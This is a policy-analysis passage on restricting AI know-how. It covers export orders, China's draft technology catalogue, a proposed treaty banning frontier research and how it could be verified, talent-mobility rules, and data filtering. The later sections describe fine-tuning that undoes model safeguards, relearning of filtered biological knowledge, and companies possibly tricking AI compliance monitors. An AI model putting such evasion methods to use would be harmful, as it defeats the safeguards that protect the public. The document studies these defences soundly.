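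The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention. Such letters let the government act much faster than it could through legislation or ordinary rule-making. This one relied on provisions about foreign military intelligence, which the regulations tie to specific countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using those provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

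Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The head of the department's export control bureau told members of Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

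The order concerned the use of finished models, which a company can switch off. A similar order about training methods could require the company to exclude its foreign researchers from their own projects, but they would still know what they had learned. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order narrower and easier to obey, but companies would have to collect sensitive information about customers and staff.

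### China's draft catalogue

China is now preparing to control the export of many more AI technologies. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Of the 40, it would ban the export of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

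The prohibited class includes AI that generates and alters malicious code. It also covers the core technology of large models trained on what China legally defines as "core data", and high-performing AI agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The restricted class includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, designs for certain advanced chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

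*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine, details the draft's numerical limits for large models. A model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable values that make up its weights), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. It is also restricted if the model was trained on "important data", a broader legal class than core data. An agent's technology is restricted if, for example, the agent can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among 200 outside tools, at stated levels of accuracy.

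The fixed limits will become less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below the limit. The top-ten criterion adjusts as the leading models improve, but it depends on whose ranking officials use. A model can also drop out of the class when foreign competitors overtake it.

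A company needs a licence if restricted technology moves from China to another country. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports how the commerce ministry said it would treat the common ways Chinese AI reaches foreign users.

| How restricted AI reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A model installed on computers abroad | Needs an export licence |
| A model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the company files |
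| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Online access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |

Automatic licences also cover making chips abroad, working on international standards, and doing joint research that uses foreign resources. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

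These exceptions matter because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight. 荣 applies the limits to several of them. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion for public technology does not cover it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and meets the top-ten criterion, but its weights are already public. The draft would therefore not restrict many of the models from which foreign developers learn most. The companies' unpublished training methods could presumably still require a licence.

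The ministry said the draft was partly meant to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by groups that obtain malicious AI tools. Economic interests are also prominent. A trade professor says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue helps keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology.

荣 connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was over. The authorities had to use foreign investment rules after the technology had moved. Under the new catalogue, they could intervene when a company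 first transferred the technology abroad.

One part of the policy took effect on 16 October and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies on the commerce ministry's online system. Companies must register when they sell a technology to a foreign owner, license its use abroad or let control of it pass to a foreign entity, even if the transfer was already under way. Registration lets officials see who is transferring what before they settle the final rules.

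Public consultation closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Reports up to early November mention no final list, and it is unclear whether the ministries have adopted one since. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The controls should work best on sales, licences and takeovers, because these involve contracts and large payments. The ministry says exporters of solar technology will need their licence to complete formalities with banks, tax offices and customs. An engineer who describes a training method at a conference abroad goes through none of these formalities. The draft also does not stop Chinese companies from publishing, although the filing requirement would give the government advance notice of open-source releases and a procedure it could later tighten. According to AsiaOne, officials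 had talked with major companies earlier in the year about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### Forbidding the research

Classification and export licences cannot prevent independent discovery, but a ban on research could. The ban would need to apply almost everywhere, because if one country stopped alone, others would do the work instead.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The agreement would limit the compute used for training and restrict research so that better algorithms could not make up for the missing compute. The paper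 estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

*Article VIII*, the treaty's research clause on the website If Anyone Builds It, restricts research on methods of creating frontier models that are more capable or cheaper to develop and run. It also restricts research on approaches to AI beyond machine learning, better AI chips and better ways of making them. It further restricts research on training models across scattered computers or on consumer hardware, which would help people evade the limits on compute even if it made no model more capable.

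A division of a new international agency would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, and the agency could review the work. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The agency could move the boundaries as the science changed.

This flexibility is useful because nobody can predict which methods will matter. It also gives the agency great power over a vague category. More efficient ways to run a medical model could fall under the first heading, and "paradigms beyond machine learning" could include a good deal of academic computer science. Researchers would avoid some permitted work if they could not tell whether it was allowed.

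In the United States, the ban on teaching and publishing would face the same First Amendment objections as classification, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution. A rule against running certain experiments would be easier to defend, because it restricts what people do more than what they say.

### Looking for research that needs no visible facility

The practical objection to a research ban is that inspectors would have little to find. AI research may need only an idea and a few chips, whereas uranium enrichment needs a large industrial site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) provides strong evidence for this objection, citing an analysis by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in data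 centres, or roughly 10^21 operations in total.

Eight of these chips fit in one machine. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10^21 operations in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

He replies that small experiments are only part of the research. Many ideas that look good in a small test fail in a large model, and some of the most important improvements bring their full benefit only at large scale, so researchers would eventually need a big cluster to find out whether an idea worked. Under the treaty, inspectors would already be monitoring most big clusters, and they could review the training code for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret group might invent a technique on eight chips, but it would risk exposure when it tried to use it at scale.

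Scher also expects people to be easier to monitor than small machines. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could advance the frontier. He expects that most would stop if the work became a crime, and that investors would withdraw their money. He guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

Such a fall in effort could matter even if the ban never stopped everyone. Suppose algorithmic progress normally cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and that progress slows in proportion to effort. At a tenth of the effort, the yearly factor would be 3^0.1, or about 1.12. Outsiders would then need about 21 years to cut the compute needed tenfold, compared with about two years at the normal pace. The assumption of proportional slowing probably overstates the ban's effect, because those who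 continued might be unusually able or determined and might focus on the most promising ideas.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support compliance. He trusts intelligence agencies and whistleblowers most to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and offer asylum to their families. Inspectors could interview researchers and obtain international search warrants, since people who do difficult research usually keep records.

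Known AI companies would face closer supervision. They would register research plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. Auditors could work permanently on site, as government inspectors have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could search code and experiment logs for banned work and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not learn trade secrets. Scher acknowledges that companies might trick these systems, and that outsiders would need proof that the checks covered all the code.

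These measures should work reasonably well against established companies, which have known premises, many potential whistleblowers and a lot to lose. Academics working alone would be harder to find, but they would probably make slow progress and might expose themselves by publishing their results. A government running its own secret project would be the hardest case, because it could hide a data centre, vet the staff and punish informants. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so, which suggests that even a strong inspection right may do little when using it would provoke another state.

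Scher warns that governments could also use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. People who had not been accused of anything would face interviews, searches and monitoring of their work computers.

AI systems that do research weaken his reply. The small number of human experts helps inspectors only while projects need those experts, and AI already does much of the research work at leading companies. A secret project could run many copies of a capable model, which would not expose it by talking to journalists or seeking asylum. Scher expects that once AI can do the research by itself, a violator will need only compute. He therefore wants the treaty to keep such models from spreading and to monitor what people ask AI systems to do. He notes that close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

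This kind of monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. The longer they wait to adopt one, the more its success will depend on finding the hardware.

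## Can immigration, travel and employment rules hold know-how in place?

Much of what researchers know is in their heads, not in documents that a government can lock up, so governments and employers also try to control where researchers study, travel and work. They want to keep foreigners from learning what their experts know, keep those experts from leaving, and attract experts from elsewhere, but these aims conflict. Strict screening of foreign students deters people the country wants to recruit. A travel ban on leading experts gives ambitious young researchers a reason to go abroad before they are important enough to be covered.

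### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

For more than a century, Britain tried to keep its skilled workers at home. In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit workers in wool, metals and watchmaking for jobs abroad. A worker already abroad who ignored an official warning to return within six months could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. Parliament later extended the ban to other textile trades, raised the fine for recruiters to £500 per worker, and forbade the export of many tools and machines.

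These laws targeted the main way industrial knowledge spread. A history of the period from Grove Atlantic says there were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, says that even foreigners who bought a machine or learned its design often needed experienced people to make progress.

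France systematically recruited English workmen. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, from a European network of industrial heritage sites, describes John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester. For several decades he enticed workmen to France and obtained samples of tools and products for the French government. The British Parliament responded with further restrictions.

The best-known emigrant was Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machinery as an apprentice in Derbyshire. He sailed to New York in 1789 with no drawings and without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he and local craftsmen had built a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island, largely from his memory. In *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), the historian David Landes estimated that about 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825.

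Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied enforcement from 1780 to 1843 using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of it. Officials were very ingenious, but the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. Part of the problem was a weak state. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance.

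Many industrialists also opposed the restrictions because they lost foreign customers and expected other countries to develop their own machines instead. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but restricted machinery exports until 1843, so in the years between, a mechanic could legally move to France and build some machines there that were illegal to export.

Britain kept a long industrial lead while the ban lasted, but the ban may have contributed little to it. In another study, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy found that entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted only parts of the new technology. Market conditions and technical limits affected what they adopted and when, as did official efforts to help or hinder them.

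Modern governments have passports, computerised border checks and far more officials, so they can stop a named person much more reliably. But they still have to know whom to stop, and an engineer can now explain a method to someone abroad without leaving home.

### Refusing visas to students

Licences for deemed exports limit what foreign staff may see at work, while visa rules can keep people out of the country. The main American rule for Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from coming for graduate study or research if they have ties to an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden kept the order, and it was still in force at the end of 2025.

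*Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The State Department refused nearly 2,000 visas under the order in the 2021 financial year. These figures don't measure how much know-how the order protected, since a rejected applicant can study in another country or read the same papers at home.

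Whether a refusal protects know-how also depends on what the student would have done after graduating. Let s be the share of students who would stay in the United States, B the benefit from each one who stays, and H the harm from each one who takes know-how home. Refusing the whole group is worthwhile only if:

(1 − s) × H > s × B

CSET found in 2022 that about 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017. At that rate, admitting such students would do more harm than good only if each one who returned did, on average, more than nine times as much harm as each one who stayed did good. If only half stayed, the average harm would only have to exceed the average benefit.

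Students from military-linked institutions are probably more likely to return, and what they learn may do more harm, so the formula supports narrow screening over a general ban. The formula doesn't account for people who stay and pass on secrets, or for people who return and cause no harm.

Leading AI researchers also tend to stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one.

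Keeping Chinese students out would not have prevented China from developing strong AI teams either. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had experience in the United States. But that quarter may have taught their colleagues a good deal, so their share of the team may understate the value of their training.

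The United States once tried to hold back an expert's knowledge by delaying his departure. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The government stopped him from leaving for five years, reportedly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. The delay made his knowledge of particular American projects less useful, but he could still train engineers and organise research.

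### Americans and Chinese chipmaking

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. The rule applies even if the work involves no American equipment or controlled documents.

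Within days, American makers of chip equipment responded by withdrawing engineers from Chinese factories, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

Some people left their jobs, but others could escape the rule by changing their legal status. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

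The department narrowed the rule in 2023 to exempt Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. The revised rule was still in force in 2025. The rule's effect on Chinese output is hard to isolate because the United States restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time.

The rule probably worked so quickly because advanced factories need specialists on site, and many of them worked for companies that could not risk breaking American law. A similar rule for AI would have less effect on a Chinese laboratory with few American staff. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that existing rules can require an American to get a licence before helping to train a model for Chinese military intelligence.

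### The fee for H-1B visas

The H-1B is a temporary American visa for skilled foreign workers. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers from abroad. He wanted to protect American jobs and wages, but the fee also affects whether foreign experts bring their know-how to the United States or take it elsewhere.

The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas. Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that these former students make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

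On 8 June 2026 a federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa fee as a tax that Congress had never authorised. In July the appeals court refused to restore it while the case continued (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In September Trump extended the order imposing the fee until 21 September 2027 (Sen, 2026, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*). But the ruling still barred the government from collecting the money.

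The administration is also trying to introduce a fee through ordinary rule-making. In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging $103,265 per visa (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*). It got this figure by dividing the government's annual immigration costs of about $8.8 billion by the 85,000 visas available under the yearly cap. An immigration lawyer told Osmonbekov that this version had a better chance of surviving in court.

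Employers' registrations for the yearly visa lottery fell by 38.5 per cent, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to the human resources association SHRM. They still filled all 85,000 places, the law firm Mintz (2026) reported in July. The lottery also began to favour better-paid jobs that year, and the share of selected workers with American advanced degrees rose from 57 to 71.5 per cent. The fee and the new lottery rule therefore seem to have changed the mix of workers who came more than their number.

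Outsourcing companies cut their registrations the most. According to a White House figure that Sen reports, registrations by the biggest of them fell by 92 per cent, to 2,055. These companies mostly supply ordinary technology services, so the figure is weak evidence about AI research. An extra $100,000 matters little to a company that offers a researcher $200 million, but a small startup might have to give up a recruit.

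### Where people go instead

When companies can't bring workers to the United States, some hire them abroad. In 2004, the government sharply reduced the number of H-1B visas, which affected some companies much more than others. Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020) linked visa records with data on American multinationals and their foreign branches. NBER's summary of the study, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), reports that after the cut, companies dependent on skilled foreign workers increased employment abroad 27 per cent more than less dependent companies did.

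Glennon also used visa lotteries. Because chance decided who received a visa, the companies' other plans could not explain the result. The multinationals best able to move work abroad hired 0.9 people there for every rejected visa. Most of the expansion was in Canada, India and China. The study covers many industries in the 2000s, before the current competition for AI staff, but companies still respond this way. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is expanding in India partly because of changes to visa processing, according to Geo News.

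When an American company hires engineers abroad, the risk of spreading know-how depends on the country. An engineer in Vancouver works in an allied country, while one in Beijing trains colleagues who may later join Chinese competitors. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its former staff later held senior positions at Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese technology companies. Moving jobs to China may therefore spread more know-how than admitting the same people to the United States.

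Startups have fewer alternatives than large companies. Research that Glennon described to Osmonbekov found that startups that lose out on H-1B workers are less likely to obtain patents, be sold successfully or list on a stock market. So visa limits can strengthen the largest companies against domestic competitors, even if the limits have little effect on foreign competitors.

Other countries compete for workers whom the United States turns away or leaves uncertain about their status. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to H-1B visa holders, and applications reached the limit of 10,000 within two days. *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that technology workers are choosing well-paid jobs in countries with more stable immigration laws.

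Investigations at home can also drive people away. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that was meant to keep American know-how from China. It led to prosecutions of many academics for failing to disclose links with China. Stanford University's *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024) found that departures of Chinese-born scientists then rose by 75 per cent, with about two thirds of them going to China. The pandemic and better opportunities in China probably caused some of the increase. By the time the department ended the initiative in 2022, scientists had taken years of American experience to China.

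### China's exit rules

China is trying to keep its AI experts from leaving. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. From early 2026 the government also restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

In September it extended the restrictions to some of their families. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that officials had told AI specialists about the change. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips abroad, and officials expect to add more people to the list. Covering families makes it harder for an expert to leave on holiday and not return, since relatives might have to stay behind.

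A separate set of public rules took effect on 15 September. They let officials stop anyone suspected of breaching export controls or technology trade rules from leaving China, if the breach could endanger the country's industries or technology, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Someone who engages in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after returning to China.

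China's new exit controls can stop engineers and company founders from leaving, according to Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly officials interpret the rules.

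No one has yet published a measurement of how much know-how these restrictions have kept in China. The restrictions can probably stop well-known people from taking jobs abroad, because the government knows who they are and controls the border. They also make deals like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus harder, since the founders of an AI company can't easily move its core staff abroad first. But they do nothing about techniques that Chinese companies publish.

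China could lose talent in the long run because of the restrictions. Bloomberg's account suggests that specialists with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home must now expect that a successful career in China could make it hard to leave again. Meanwhile, to attract people from elsewhere, China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without a job offer.

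### Non-competes and paid notice

Employers can also restrict moves within a country. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period. During a paid notice period, often called garden leave in Britain, the person stays employed and paid but may have no work and no access to the company's systems. Both are meant to let the employee's knowledge go out of date before a competitor can use it.

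| Place | Ordinary limits on joining a competitor | Special rules for sensitive technology |
|---|---|---|
| California | Non-competes are void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | Federal export controls and trade secret law |
| United Kingdom | Courts enforce non-competes that go no further than the employer reasonably needs | No general list of technologies that limits where British experts may work |
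| Taiwan | Non-competes can last two years if the employer pays at least half the former salary | People who do certain state-funded work need approval to visit mainland China; economic espionage involving core technology carries 5 to 12 years in prison |
| South Korea | Courts enforce reasonable non-competes | Companies can restrict designated experts from joining foreign competitors; leaking core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison |

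California has rejected non-competes since 1872. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

Most leading American AI companies are in California, so their researchers can move between them easily. Several OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021. An enforceable one-year non-compete could have delayed them or kept them at OpenAI.

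Britain gives employers more power to delay such moves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of six months for some staff in Britain and up to a year for senior researchers, and was paying some of them while they did no work. In November 2025 the government asked for views on options for reforming non-competes, including a ban.

Michigan provides the best-known evidence on how much non-competes reduce movement. The state banned them in 1905 and repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, during a wider reform of competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors' moves between employers before and after the repeal, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes.

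*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) estimated that inventors in Michigan became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to those in the comparison states, after Michigan began enforcing non-compete agreements. An earlier draft had put the fall at 34 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The fall was about twice as large for inventors whose skills were specific to one company or a narrow technical field. Frontier AI researchers are specialists too, which suggests a larger effect on them, although they receive much better offers than a typical inventor did in the 1980s.

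Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that the change led some inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger among inventors whose work was more influential and who collaborated more. Michigan employers kept more of their staff from joining local competitors, but the state lost some of its best inventors.

Non-competes can also hold down pay and make it harder to start a company. Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* found that job changes then rose by about 11 per cent and new recruits' pay by about 4 per cent. People who favour wide access to know-how see this movement as a benefit, because it brings experienced workers to new companies that may have better ideas about how to use their skills.

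### Suing over secrets

Where non-competes are void, companies rely mainly on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not cover an employee's general skill, so an engineer who has learned to recognise a failing training run can use that judgement in the next job. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court also may not stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

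In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees but had not adequately alleged that OpenAI encouraged it or used the secrets.

xAI had more success against one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. In a separate case in 2025, it accused him of copying confidential files and obtained an order that temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. As in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, evidence about files gave the court something specific to act on.

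### Core technologies in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea go further because a few companies there hold manufacturing know-how that Chinese chipmakers badly want. In 2022 Taiwan created a crime of economic espionage for "national core key technologies". It also prosecutes Chinese companies that recruit engineers illegally, often through disguised local offices. In March 2025 it announced investigations of 11 such companies. Taiwan punishes recruiters as well as the people who leave, as Parliament did in 1718.

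In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people under the espionage law in a case about the most advanced process at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. They sought prison sentences of up to 14 years. One of the accused had left TSMC for the local branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, so the law can also restrict transfers of know-how to companies from friendly countries.

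The career of Liang Mong-song, a former senior TSMC engineer, shows that an engineer can still take years of experience to a competitor after a work restriction ends. Liang left TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung, its South Korean competitor. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which went on to make much more advanced chips.

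South Korea lets companies that hold strategic technologies name key experts, sign agreements with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for records of their travel. But in December 2025, Korean prosecutors said that former Samsung staff had helped the Chinese company CXMT develop advanced memory chips. According to the prosecutors, one employee copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which avoided the alarms that copying files might have set off. CXMT began mass production in 2023, so the charges came too late to stop it from getting the technology.

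Neither country's law is easy to apply to AI research in general. A chipmaking process belongs to a few companies, works only with very expensive equipment and stays useful for years. Many AI insights have none of these properties. A list of core AI techniques would also need constant revision, and foreign intelligence services might learn from it which techniques to look for.

### Slowing know-how or sending it to a rival

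Rules that slightly reduce how often people move do little to protect an insight simple enough for one person to take to a competitor. Suppose fifty people know a technique and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of moving to a competitor. On average, the first of them moves after about 73 days. If non-competes reduce moves by 8 per cent, the average rises only to about 79 days.

Delaying each person who leaves does much more. If everyone obeys a one-year restriction, the competitor must wait an extra year for its first recruit. If methods elsewhere become three times as efficient each year, others can use that time to match a technique that originally cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Many AI secrets can therefore lose their advantage during a period of paid notice, provided that employees keep quiet while they wait.

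Skill in large-scale engineering stays useful longer, and a competitor may need a whole team to acquire it. A modest reduction in the number of people who move could therefore help a little, but a one-year wait only delays the transfer. Exit restrictions can last longer, so China's are probably the strongest of these measures for keeping particular people in place. They also interfere most with people's lives, which makes experts abroad reluctant to return and could leave China with fewer experts to keep.

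Broad visa limits are the most likely to help a rival, because they leave people free to work anywhere except the country that turned them away. Prosecutions that frighten resident scientists have the same drawback. Narrow visa screening and the rule on US persons have a better chance of slowing the transfer of know-how, but only where the rival cannot find or train replacements.

Paid notice costs a frontier developer little in comparison. If five of the fifty people leave each year and each earns $1 million, a year's paid notice for those five costs $5 million. The field loses more, because five experienced researchers do no research for a year, including any who would have worked on safety. In California, an employer can offer the same salary for waiting, but an employee who prefers a competitor's offer can usually resign and start the new job the next day.

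## Can access to training data be controlled?

The owner of a dataset can restrict access to it, which nobody can do with the know-how in an engineer's head. Whether the restriction works depends mostly on how many copies already exist and how much an equivalent dataset would cost to produce.

### Four kinds of data

Public web text, the main training data for language models, is nearly impossible to control because many people already have copies. The nonprofit Common Crawl has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away, and other groups publish cleaned versions that are ready for training. A government could order websites to block the programs that collect text, but this would protect only new pages, since nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

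Publishers, online forums and businesses can refuse access to their private collections, charge for it, or sue those who copy them without permission. Reddit reportedly agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. But private collections leak too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer beyond the reach of American courts could use the same libraries at much less risk.

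Specialist scientific data often comes from expensive experiments that few laboratories can do. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) reports that *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a US National Academies report, found well-curated biological datasets to be scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Controlling access to specialist data is plausible if it begins before the data is first published, while one laboratory or repository still holds the only copy.

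Developers also make data themselves, such as worked solutions and practice tasks that a program can mark. This data never has to leave the company, so a developer can protect it as it would an algorithmic insight. Outside contractors are a weak point because they often write tasks for several competitors. After Meta bought 49 per cent of the data supplier Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly moved work elsewhere. Rivals can also write their own tasks or train on a model's outputs, so guarding this data protects a developer's lead only until they do.

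### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Restricting a dataset achieves little if a model can learn the same things from other material. Researchers can test this by removing a subject from the training data and measuring how much worse the model answers questions about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training collection. A less strict version used a small AI model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for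 training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that is close to weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, and their abilities in other subjects did not noticeably suffer.

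The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning after up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They think good data may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

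Filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract that contained the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up what it had not learned in training, though this may not help an attacker much, because the attacker could read the same page. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of chosen subjects, blocked this use of the prompt, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

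Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and did not reliably get safer models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost any part of the data.

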